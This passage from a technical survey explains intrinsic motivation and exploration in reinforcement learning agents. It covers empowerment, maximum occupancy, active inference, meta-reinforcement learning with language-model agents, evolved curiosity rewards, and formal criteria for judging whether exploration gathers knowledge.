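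What counts as an option also depends on the agent's senses. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a grid world with a box in the middle. The agent's empowerment was the same everywhere when it couldn't see the box, but higher near the box when it could, even though seeing the box gave it no more power to change the world.

An agent that seeks empowerment usually moves to the reachable state where its empowerment is highest. In the corridor, it would go to cell 3 and stay there. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that empowerment depends on the state, the available actions and how the world works, but not on the agent's policy. So the agent gets full credit for options it never uses. The maximum occupancy principle, by contrast, gives credit only for variety in what the agent will do.

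This difference appeared in the 2024 experiments. In the four rooms, an empowerment-seeking agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. With the cart, it kept the pole close to upright, where small pushes can lead to the most varied results.

In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed a related idea from physics, a hypothetical force that pushes a system towards states with the greatest variety of possible future paths over a fixed period. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* describes simulations in which a particle moved to the centre of a box, a pendulum on a sliding pivot swung upright and stayed there, and other models behaved in ways that resembled tool use and cooperation.

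Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the theory does not explain the simpler results. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If the random jolts have the same variance ν everywhere, then each step of a particle moving in one dimension has an entropy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\nu)$$

wherever the particle is. Every starting point then has the same path entropy, so there is no direction in which entropy increases and the force is zero. Bouncing off the walls of the box does not change this. Walls that destroyed the particle would, but the original simulations used walls that it bounced off. Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool use and cooperation, though Wissner-Gross and Freer had not mentioned that they were necessary.

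Moreno-Bote and colleagues interpret the theory as maximising the entropy of the final state rather than of the whole path. This would help explain the particle's behaviour. If the particle starts at a wall, it can spread in only one direction, so in a wide box its final state has one bit less entropy than if it had started in the middle.

Kappen's criticism also helps explain why terminal states are so important to the maximum occupancy principle. In open space, where every position offers the same actions and nothing can kill the agent, the principle produces an ordinary random walk. The agent has a reason to plan only if some positions leave it more future options than others.

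### A test with hidden food

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared their agents with active inference agents, whose behaviour varied much less. They prove that, in a known world, minimising expected free energy (G) leads to a deterministic policy except where there are ties.

Kiefer had two objections. The agents could see everything in these experiments, so the part of G that favours informative observations had nothing to do. In a fuller version of active inference, the agent is also uncertain about which plan it will follow, and minimises

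$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(\pi)}[G(\pi)] - H(Q(\pi))$$

where Q(π) is the probability it gives to each plan. The last term favours keeping several plans open, so the agent should not always settle on one.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) addresses both points. Its agents lived on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, an empty source had a 20% chance of refilling and, in the main version, a full one had a 20% chance of becoming empty. An agent could check a source only by standing on it, so after the agent left, its estimated chance of finding food there drifted towards 50%. The agents could store up to 30 units of energy, used one per step and got 15 from a full source.

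When its energy was above about 15 units, the entropy-seeking agent roamed the grid and often switched between the two sources. Below that, it headed for food. No one had programmed this threshold. An agent can wander until its energy runs low, and then it has to act predictably for a while to have choices later.

The active inference agent treated all living states as equally desirable and starvation as undesirable. A setting called d controlled how consistently it chose the best action. With d = 10, it spent 99.8% of its time at one food source and lived for an average of 4,883 steps. With d = 0.5, it explored most of the grid but lived for an average of only 539 steps.

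The most useful comparison is at d = 0.8, where the two agents lived for a similar time and their individual choices were about equally random:

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The entropy-seeking agent travelled far partly because it took account of how much variety each place would allow it later, as well as because it chose randomly. The active inference agent mostly moved around near food.

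This is good evidence that the two methods differ on this grid, but the grid gave the active inference agent little reason to explore. The only uncertainty was about the food, so hunger and the search for information drew the agent to the same two squares. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect the agent to explore more widely in worlds with other things to find out.

The result also depends on the active inference agent's penalty for death. Its stated preferences implied a penalty of about 1,382, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100. With the higher penalty, the agent lived much longer but covered less of the grid. With no penalty, it could prefer being nearly dead to having full energy, unless d was high.

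The empowerment-seeking agent went to a food source and stayed nearby. It looked only five steps ahead, and the other source was eight steps away, so its lack of exploration may have as much to do with its short horizon as with empowerment itself. Looking ten steps ahead would have meant considering about 9.8 million sequences of actions instead of 3,125. The maximum occupancy agent could plan much further ahead because entropy adds up from one step to the next, so it could calculate the value of each state from the values of the states that follow.

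### What the designer still supplies

Wissner-Gross told Live Science (*Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*) that the entropic system "does not require the explicit specification of a goal". Nobody tells such a system to balance a pole or find food, but someone still had to choose the quantity it maximises.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues explicitly put a single objective at the top of their theory, with drives such as thirst and goals such as reaching a well below it. They argue that otherwise each goal would need another goal to explain why an animal pursues it, without end. A maximum occupancy agent therefore has an objective, and is goal-free only in the sense that it has no task reward or preferred outcomes.

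The method is "reward-free" only in the sense that it uses no extrinsic reward, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define as any reward that does not depend on the agent's policy or on how likely each result is. Entropy depends on both, so it is not extrinsic, but it is still a reward in the ordinary sense of a number that the agent tries to increase. To train the Ant, they used an existing algorithm that normally combines a task reward with an entropy bonus, and set the task reward to zero.

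The objective rewards variable behaviour directly, but looking for food, evading the cat and learning to walk are emergent because the objective doesn't specify them. The variability isn't novelty-seeking, because the principle favours actions that are improbable under the agent's own policy, not places the agent has seldom visited. With the same position and charge, the house robot would choose between the kitchen and the study in the same way whether it had visited the kitchen nine times and the study once, or each five times.

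Kiefer, who sees all three theories as ways of maximising entropy under constraints, raises a deeper problem. The theories differ in what the agent varies and what limits it:

| Theory | What the agent keeps varied | What limits the variety |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The outcomes it could bring about | It must be able to control them |
| Active inference | Its future states | They must fit its model and preferences |
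| Maximum occupancy | Its actions and, if β > 0, their results | Apparently nothing |

Kiefer argues that the last theory has a hidden constraint. In the simulations, death has zero entropy because a dead agent cannot choose actions. But a dead body decays and its matter spreads into the surroundings, so death physically leads to much higher entropy. An agent that sought only to maximize entropy should therefore favor death. The simulated agent avoids it only because the designer has separated the agent from its environment and given it actions that it would lose by dying. For Kiefer, this amounts to a requirement that the agent keep existing.

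Suppose the agent in the earlier calculation still has two safe actions and one fatal one, but we now count its decay after death as state entropy, with ten equally likely next states at every step. Death is then worth ln 10 / 0.1 ≈ 23.0 instead of 0, and the agent chooses the fatal action about 76% of the time.

This objection is strongest when β is positive. With β = 0, only the agent's own actions count, so the disorder of its remains doesn't matter. But someone still has to decide what counts as an action and when actions stop. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues accept part of this when they write that terminal states show the agent "what not to do". Mylonas and Moreno-Bote likewise compare the treatment of terminal states to the explicit preference for survival in active inference.

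How much the hidden constraint matters depends on where the terminal states come from. An empty battery would leave the house robot unable to act, so treating that state as terminal just describes the robot's situation. But the Ant's simulation ended whenever its body touched the ground, even though a fallen animal can still kick its legs and try to get up. The Ant was never instructed to walk, but this rule built in a constraint against falling.

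## Exploration learned because it pays

Maximum occupancy agents roam because their objective rewards variety. An agent rewarded only for succeeding at a task can also have a reason to explore, because what it learns now may help it get more reward later. Decision theorists call this expected extra reward the value of information.

### When a look is worth the cost

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives either 0.9 every time or nothing every time, and the agent assigns equal probability to each possibility.

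If the agent has only one pull, it should take the sure 0.5 from the first lever, because the second is worth 0.45 on average. With two pulls, it should start with the second lever. Half the time it will get 0.9 and pull the same lever again, for a total of 1.8. Otherwise it will get nothing and switch to the first lever, for a total of 0.5. The average is 1.15, compared with 1.0 for pulling the first lever twice. Trying the unknown lever lowers the expected reward on the first pull by 0.05 but raises it on the second by 0.20.

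This only works if the agent has a memory and the lever stays the same. If the agent forgets the result, or someone resets the lever at random between pulls, starting with the second lever brings at most 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. The agent also has to care enough about the second pull. With a discount factor γ, exploring is better only if

$$0.45 + 0.70\gamma > 0.50 + 0.50\gamma$$

which means that γ must be greater than 0.25.

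The information must also be able to change what the agent does. Suppose the second lever pays either 0.4 or nothing. Pulling it once would still provide a full bit of information, but the first lever is better in both cases, so a reward-seeking agent would never try the second. An agent that sought information gain would try it. The reward-seeking agent is more like Kidd and Hayden's gambler, who pays to learn an outcome only because of the money it will bring.

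### Learning how to explore

The calculation is easy with two levers but soon becomes impractical with more options and longer time horizons. Meta-reinforcement learning avoids it by training an agent across many tasks, so that it learns how to learn within a new one. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) presented early versions in November 2016.

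Both used a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Duan and colleagues' network attempts each new task for several episodes in a row. It receives its last action and reward as inputs, and its internal state persists until the task changes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes. Discoveries in the first episode can raise the reward in later ones, so training favours networks that explore early. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this need to explore as implicit in the objective.

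After training, the weights can stay fixed. The network still adapts to a new task because its internal state changes with what it observes. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network whose training has fully succeeded acts like an agent that does the whole calculation. With our two levers, it would try the second one when it had two pulls left and avoid it when it had one. (Yoshida's agent, which learned to look elsewhere when its food moved, is a survival version of the same idea.)

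Researchers often test exploration with "bandit" problems, named after slot machines. Each lever gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and 0 otherwise. With five levers and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned 78.7 on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a calculation that gives the best possible strategy in some versions of the problem. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same network could match the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so it was capable of the better strategy but had not found it by training on reward.

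Duan and colleagues also put agents in small mazes, where they saw only the view in front of them and had to reach the same hidden target in each of two episodes. The best-trained agent took an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. It usually explored in the first episode and went back to the target in the second, but sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again.

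Wang and colleagues' network played bandits with two levers for 100 pulls at a time. With its weights fixed, it did better than two standard exploration methods, though worse than the Gittins index. When the researchers stopped showing the network the reward it had received, its performance fell to chance. The network learned when to explore from the reward, but early in training the researchers also gave it a bonus for unpredictable choices so that it would try enough things to learn from. They gradually phased this bonus out.

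### A greedy agent that tries things

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) proposes that an agent needs three conditions to explore without any bonus, the same three that matter in the lever example: tasks that recur, a memory, and credit for rewards that come later.

The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, plus a small set of added trainable weights. The agent estimated the value of each available action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It was "greedy", meaning it always took the action with the highest estimate. It was trained on records of random play, so it didn't have to learn from its own actions that trying things could increase its reward.

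The two tasks were a bandit with three levers and Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Frozen Lake, the only reward was 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps. After each episode, the task changed with probability 1/n, so each bandit or grid lasted n episodes on average. Rentschler and Roberts then shortened these runs, or cut the number of tokens (small units of text) that the model could read at once. They scaled the scores so that 0 is the average for random play and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best strategy.

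| Average episodes per task | Memory in tokens | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 30 | 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

The agent did no better than chance when tasks stopped recurring or its memory became too short. Frozen Lake needed more memory because its episodes are longer.

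Rentschler and Roberts removed the third condition by setting the discount between episodes to zero. A bandit agent then has no reason to give up reward now for the sake of a later pull, so in the lever example it would always take the sure 0.5. Surprisingly, the agent's performance in the bandits hardly changed. In Frozen Lake the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still well above chance.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model was doing something like Thompson sampling, in which an agent makes a random guess about each lever's reward, based on its results so far, and pulls the lever with the highest guess. A lever it has rarely tried will sometimes get a high guess, so the agent will try it without planning ahead. The researchers think the model's estimates may vary similarly with the details of a long record. As evidence, they ran the agent repeatedly on the same bandit and found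 that its choices differed between runs at first and became more consistent later. But they had started each run with a different record of random play, which could make the first choices differ even if the model did nothing like sampling. They acknowledge that they have no theory to establish the mechanism.

This exploration may have a simpler explanation. If a lever's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an untried lever should pay half the time. If its first pull fails, that estimate drops to 1/3, so an agent that maximizes only the expected payoff of its next pull will switch to an untried lever. This behavior is closer to that of Ashby's homeostat, which changed its settings only when something went wrong, than to information-seeking.

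Such an agent can do quite well. Duan and colleagues tested a greedy rule that starts with this kind of estimate. In the bandits with five levers and 100 pulls, it earned 74.8, which is 88% of the way from random choice to the Gittins index.

### Does more reward mean more exploration?

Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as choosing actions in order to acquire information, but they measure it mainly by total reward. This makes their conclusions less certain, because reward also depends on whether the agent has time to use what it learns. Thompson sampling scored 0.614 when each bandit lasted 30 episodes and −0.066 when it lasted one, though it chose levers the same way in both cases. So when their own agent's score fell, it may have been exploring just as much but benefiting less. An agent with a short memory could also explore and then forget what it had found.

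An agent can also earn more reward by exploring less. Duan and colleagues trained a network on random environments with ten states and five actions. Over ten short episodes, it earned a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for a method that adds a bonus for rarely visited states and actions. They think the network did better because there was too little time to learn the whole environment and it stopped exploring sooner.

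Rentschler and Roberts provide some more direct evidence by recording where their agent went in one Frozen Lake grid. In the first three episodes, it spent 85% of its time on the starting square and the one below it, although they describe its early movements as wide-ranging. In episodes 8 to 30, it spent 73% of its time on those two squares. It probably spent some of this time walking into walls, which they report as a common failure. The agent spent 9% of its early steps in holes and 0.2% of its later ones, so it had learned to avoid them. We can't tell whether it had entered them to find out what was there.

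The two levers would make a better test. An agent that maximizes only the next reward would always choose the sure 0.5. An agent that chose the unknown lever with two pulls left and the sure one with one pull left would be giving up reward for information only when it could use the information.

### Language agents that get another try

The same method works with agents that act through written commands, which often explore poorly without special training. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced a version called LaMer. Their agent gets up to three attempts at a task. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read along with the record of the failed attempt when it starts again. The reward that training assigns to an action at step t of attempt n is

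$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from the rest of that attempt and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward from a later attempt m. With their usual γ of 0.6, a success on the next attempt counts for 60% of a success now, and one on the attempt after that for 36%. An action that fails but reveals something useful can therefore still earn credit.

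Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks. In *Sokoban* the model pushes boxes onto targets, in *MineSweeper* it works out where mines are hidden, and in *Webshop* it looks for a product on a simulated shopping site. They compared LaMer with three ways of prompting the untrained model and four ordinary reinforcement learning methods. The best of these was GiGPO, which trained on the same number of attempts as LaMer but treated each one separately. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

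| | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban* | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| *MineSweeper* | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer's success rate is higher than GiGPO's by about 12 percentage points in *Sokoban*, 19 in *MineSweeper* and 14 in Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) These are relative improvements of 27%, 35% and 18%.

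In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and better overall, as we would expect if it were giving up some early success to gather information. It also did better on MineSweeper with a higher γ of about 0.9, which gives later attempts more weight. These results are decent evidence for exploration, since the agent has to uncover hidden information in both tasks.

The result in *Sokoban* probably has a different explanation, because the player can see the whole board from the start. The agent may have become better at learning from its mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues let it keep the records of its failed attempts but not its reflections, it solved 34.8% of the puzzles, fewer than GiGPO did. With the reflections alone, it solved 56.4%.

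Jiang and colleagues also found that LaMer's attempts were more varied than those of agents with ordinary training. The untrained model's attempts were the most varied of all, but it solved few tasks, so variety alone did not help much. LaMer's training carried over to some types of task the agent had not practised. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it raised success from 58% to 81% on cooling objects and putting them away. *MAGE* (2026) later applied similar training to games against other agents. It based the reward on the final episode, which gives an agent more freedom to use earlier episodes to learn about its opponent.

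### How selection could install a taste for novelty

In all these experiments, training on task reward shaped what the agent did. Evolution could also shape what an agent finds rewarding. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that this is why animals explore. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but the animals learn from inner rewards, which need not match reproduction exactly. The best inner reward for an agent is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

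$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

where h is the history of the agent's life when it learns from reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The average is over all the environments in which the agent might live.

One of their experiments used a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and the bird could see it only from the same square. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

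Singh and colleagues searched for the best combination of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done recently. The second was

$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing, while repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. The best combination gave this reward a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of only 0.147.

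| Reward | Worms eaten on average |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about eating did worst because it modeled the world as if it could see everything relevant. It expected to find worms where it had eaten them before, so it got stuck. The other bird kept moving from corridor to corridor because it was rewarded for doing something different.

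A second experiment put food in boxes. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward penalized hunger slightly less while a box was opening, so the agent practised opening boxes before there was anything to eat. When food appeared, it had already learned where to go and what to do.

Singh and colleagues cite evidence that curiosity in animals is also built in. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place rather than eat, and young children explore before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. A sound that an animal has learned to associate with food stops being rewarding if the food stops coming, but the chance to explore stays rewarding.

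These experiments show that selection for fitness can favour a reward for novelty, but not that selection would create one. The researchers included the reward because they expected it to encourage exploration, and the search only set its weight. The bird also needed this reward because its model was poor. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked could have searched them without any reward for variety. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or incomplete information.

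The most helpful inner reward also depends on the environment. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six inner rewards in simulated environments and found that their ranking changed with the type of environment. A combination of novelty and information gain did consistently well, including at collecting ordinary rewards. So selection might favour something like curiosity in many environments, though not necessarily the same kind in each.

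### When curiosity is worth having

The writer Gwern Branwen lists several conditions for curiosity in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* and thinks it emerges only when all of them hold. His piece also appears as a comment under Nate Soares's essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, in which Soares argues that an AI can do what curiosity makes people do without valuing curiosity for its own sake.

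For an agent to learn to explore, its environment has to be partly unpredictable. If the second lever gave a reward of 0.9 in every task, training could build that fact into the agent, leaving it nothing to find out. If the lever's reward changed at random before every pull, anything the agent found out would be useless. The agent must also be able to remember what it learns and use it to get more reward.

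The agent also has to live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Suppose the first lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives either 0.6 every time or nothing every time, with equal probability. The second lever's expected reward is 0.3, so the agent loses 0.2 on average by trying it. Half the time, it then gains an extra 0.1 on each later pull, which averages to 0.05 per pull. It needs four later pulls to break even and a fifth to come out ahead, so it should explore only if it has at least six pulls in all. Branwen points out that the young are much more curious than the old.

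Many individual AI systems may not meet these conditions. Each kitten has to learn to hunt, but engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot. Thousands of robots can also pool their experience or learn from recordings of people, so no single robot needs to explore much. Branwen describes a fleet in which each robot acts on one fixed theory of the world until it succeeds or is destroyed, and a shared model learns from the results. The fleet would explore effectively, although each robot would act closed-minded.

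A commenter on Soares's essay disagrees, arguing that a very capable AI could work out when it needs information, but that it first has to become that capable. The commenter thinks a curiosity drive is a good way to improve an AI's abilities when other rewards are rare. The results on *Montezuma's Revenge* offer some support, since novelty bonuses helped agents that had hardly any points to learn from. But the argument applies to training, and an AI that had finished learning might no longer need the drive.

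### Once the reward is secure

Exploration that an agent learns because it increases reward is emergent, since the reward has no term for exploration. However, these agents have a task reward, so they aren't goal-free in any of the three senses.

A demanding constraint can make an agent explore, just as a reward can. Suppose the only requirement for the agent with two pulls is an expected total of at least 1.15. It then has to start with the unknown lever, because no other plan reaches that total. If we lower the minimum to 1.0, it can pull the first lever twice and learn nothing. As with Yoshida's moving food, the constraint leads to a search only if the agent can't meet it with what it already knows.

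Moreno-Bote and colleagues object that reward can't explain why exploration continues. In a theory based on reward, curiosity is only a means of getting more reward, so behaviour should settle into a few patterns once the agent knows which actions are rewarded. Our lever agent settles after a single pull, but animals often keep exploring. Rats will explore a maze rather than stay in a home cage with free food, and zebrafish keep moving when every place is about equally rewarding.

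The evidence from the trained agents mostly fits this objection. In some of Rentschler and Roberts' runs, the agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. Jiang and colleagues ended each series of attempts at the first success, so they could not observe whether their agent would have kept exploring.

A reward-seeking agent would have a reason to keep checking a world that keeps changing, but this does not explain why a well-fed rat explores when it has nothing to gain. Singh and colleagues' account can explain this, because a reward for novelty that helped the rat's ancestors find food would still affect the rat when food is plentiful. On this account, the rat's curiosity evolved because it improved fitness, but the rat itself explores because it finds novelty intrinsically rewarding, as Burda and colleagues' game-playing agents did.

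## Does varied behaviour gather knowledge?

An agent can travel widely and find out very little. If curiosity evolved because knowledge tends to be useful later, we should judge each mechanism by what the agent has found out. Scott Viteri, Laura Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Clark Barrett propose a way to do this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, by asking whether the history that one policy collects can substitute for the history that another policy would have collected.

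### One history in place of another

Suppose a spare charger is in either the study or the hall. One robot looks in the study, while another drives in elaborate patterns around the kitchen, which it already knows well. Given the first robot's log, we could write a realistic log for the second, because the kitchen looks the same wherever the charger is. But given only the second robot's log, we would have to guess whether the first robot found the charger. Looking in the study therefore gathers more knowledge, even though the kitchen robot's movements are more varied.

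To make this exact, let a world Q be one possible way for the environment to respond to actions, and let $K_{\pi,t}(Q)$ be the probability distribution over the histories that policy π might collect in t steps in that world. A decoder G turns one history into an imitation of another. It can use random numbers, but it doesn't know which world is the real one. The error in imitating a target T from a source E is

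$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_G \, \sup_Q \, d\big(G E(Q),\, T(Q)\big)$$

where $d(u,v) = \tfrac12 \sum_z |u(z)-v(z)|$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In words, we choose the best decoder and then measure its error in the world where it does worst. Policy π explores at least as well as policy ρ if

$$\inf_{t} \, \delta(K_{\pi,t},\, K_{\rho,n}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } n$$

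so that π's history, given enough time, can reproduce any stretch of ρ's as accurately as we like. If the reverse is false, π strictly dominates ρ.

This is a reasonable test of what curiosity is for, because it doesn't assume any particular use for the knowledge. For any later decision with a reward between 0 and 1, using an imitation with an error of 0.1 instead of the real history lowers the best expected reward by at most 0.1.

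Sometimes neither policy is better. If an agent can only ever read one of two unknown bits, no policy explores completely.

### The alarm

Viteri and colleagues test several objectives on a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, though not when, and then the display goes blank. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but the display stays on. The button the agent presses determines a digit on the display, and a coin flip determines its colour. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, and it knows from the start how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the display.

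An inspecting agent loses no knowledge, because we could turn its history into a typical play-mode history by flipping coins for the colours and copying the record of when the alarm rang.

An agent that plays can't recover the missing answer by waiting. If the alarm rings, the agent knows, but a thousand silent checks are consistent both with an alarm that will never ring and with one due at the next check. A decoder that has only this silence must answer "it will ring" with the same probability, q, in both cases. It is wrong with probability 1 − q if the alarm will ring and q if it won't, and the larger of these is at least 1/2. A longer silence doesn't help, because the alarm could always be due later. For an agent that inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

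This is a strict standard. Viteri and colleagues' agents start by giving a probability of 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, and each extra step of delay is half as likely as the one before. After k silent checks, the probability that the alarm will still ring is

$$\frac{1}{2^k + 1}$$

which is about 0.1% after ten. For most purposes, the agent would by then know the answer. The error stays at 1/2 because the criterion uses the worst possible world, however unlikely that world is. Still, an agent that plays has turned down a free and immediate answer in exchange for a display that can teach it nothing.

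### Rewards that favour the display

The count bonus leads the agent to play. Viteri and colleagues use Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count for the four possible observations, and prove that over 64 or more steps, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips inspection. The proof works from 64 steps, but the real threshold may be lower. After inspection, nearly every observation is the same, so its bonus keeps shrinking. Seeing one observation n times gives a total bonus of about 2√n, so the agent collects more by dividing its steps among different observations. Over 1,000 steps, an inspecting agent collects at most about 65, while an agent that keeps pressing one play button collects at least 85. With no time limit, the total is infinite for every policy, so the bonus no longer favours either mode.

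A surprise-seeking agent also plays, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. Each new colour gives it 1 bit of surprise, and at every other step playing gives at least as much surprise as inspecting, so making the agent more farsighted does not make it inspect instead. This is the noisy-television problem again. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, the problem trapped two agents that sought unpredictable observations but not one that sought information gain.

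Maximising empowerment also leads the agent to skip inspection, but for a different reason. The colours add nothing to empowerment because the agent can't control them. The digit is the only thing it can control, and this adds 1 bit of empowerment whenever the display is active. Inspection would switch the digit off, so every policy that maximises empowerment skips it, whether we use the long-run average or any discount factor between 0 and 1. This holds for any fixed number of actions the agent looks ahead, as long as empowerment counts only the last observation.

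### Variety for its own sake

Viteri and colleagues test the maximum occupancy principle in a separate environment with five states. In the starting state, the agent can choose READ or NOISE. READ leads to one of two states depending on an unknown fact, while NOISE leads to either of two other states at random. The agent then stays in the state it reaches forever. When the entropies of actions and results have equal weight, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^H$, where H is the entropy of its result. In any given world, READ has only one possible result, so its weight is $e^0 = 1$. NOISE has two equally likely results, so its weight is $e^{\ln 2} = 2$. The agent therefore reads the fact with probability 1/3, and its error is (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3.

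If only the entropy of actions counted, as in most of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' experiments, the agent would choose READ half the time. Neither figure depends on whether there is anything to learn, so the agent would choose READ just as often if it always led to the same state and therefore revealed nothing.

Another objective, state-visitation entropy, rewards an agent for spreading its visits evenly over states. In a three-state example, the agent can choose a test or a random option. The test takes it to whichever of two states matches an unknown fact, while the random option takes it to either state with equal probability. The agent then stays there. Every optimal policy takes the random option and never learns the fact. Over many runs, this splits the visits evenly between the two states, but in any one run the agent sees only one of them, just as it would if it had taken the test.

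Skill-diversity methods give the agent a random label, called a skill, at the start of each run. They reward it for reaching states that reveal which skill it has, and for varying its actions. In a five-state example with two equally likely skills, an optimal agent has to start differently under each skill, because otherwise its state would not always reveal the skill. It can therefore take the action that reads the unknown fact under at most one skill, so it reads the fact at most half the time and may never read it.

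These examples are stronger evidence than the alarm in one respect. They have only two possible worlds, and an agent that misses the fact never gets more evidence about it, so the failure doesn't depend on a very unlikely alarm.

### Rewards for learning

An agent that seeks information gain inspects the alarm, for any finite number of steps and any discount factor between 0 and 1. With no time limit and no discount, however, every policy gains the same total of 2 bits, so playing is as good as inspecting. An agent that plays eventually becomes almost certain of the answer, and an undiscounted total doesn't depend on how long that takes.

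The tie arises because there are infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, a policy that strictly dominates another always earns more undiscounted total information gain. Suppose the least likely world has a probability of 1/16. If the average error over all the worlds is 0.001, the error in that world can be at most 0.016. With infinitely many delays, the probabilities shrink towards zero, so the average error can be tiny even when the error in one world is large.

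The theorem does not cover discounted rewards, which can lead an agent to choose less information if it comes sooner. Suppose an agent must choose between learning one bit immediately and learning that bit plus another after ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.70, so the agent takes the single bit. In favour of information gain, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) cites a related theorem that agents which seek it also learn to predict the results of actions they don't take.

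Rewarding an agent simply for changing its beliefs can go wrong. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely worlds, which we can label with four bits. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and never reveals the fourth. Without a discount, the total rewards are:

| Reward for each update | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
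| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probabilities (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared change in the square roots of probabilities (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |

When the agent learns everything at once, the probability of the true world rises by 15/16 and the others fall by 15/16 in total, so the absolute change is 30/16 ≈ 1.88. When it learns one bit, half of the remaining worlds drop to zero and the other half double in probability, a total change of 1, so three such updates earn 3. An agent rewarded for absolute change therefore prefers three one-bit updates to learning everything at once, even though they leave it with less information. The Hellinger reward has the same fault, and under either reward the agent also prefers the partial answer for any discount factor of at least 0.9.

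Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because, on average, each adds up to the change in a score of the agent's beliefs from start to finish, so splitting the evidence into more updates doesn't raise the total. In the alarm case, all four rewards favour inspection when there is a discount, so that case alone would not have revealed the fault.

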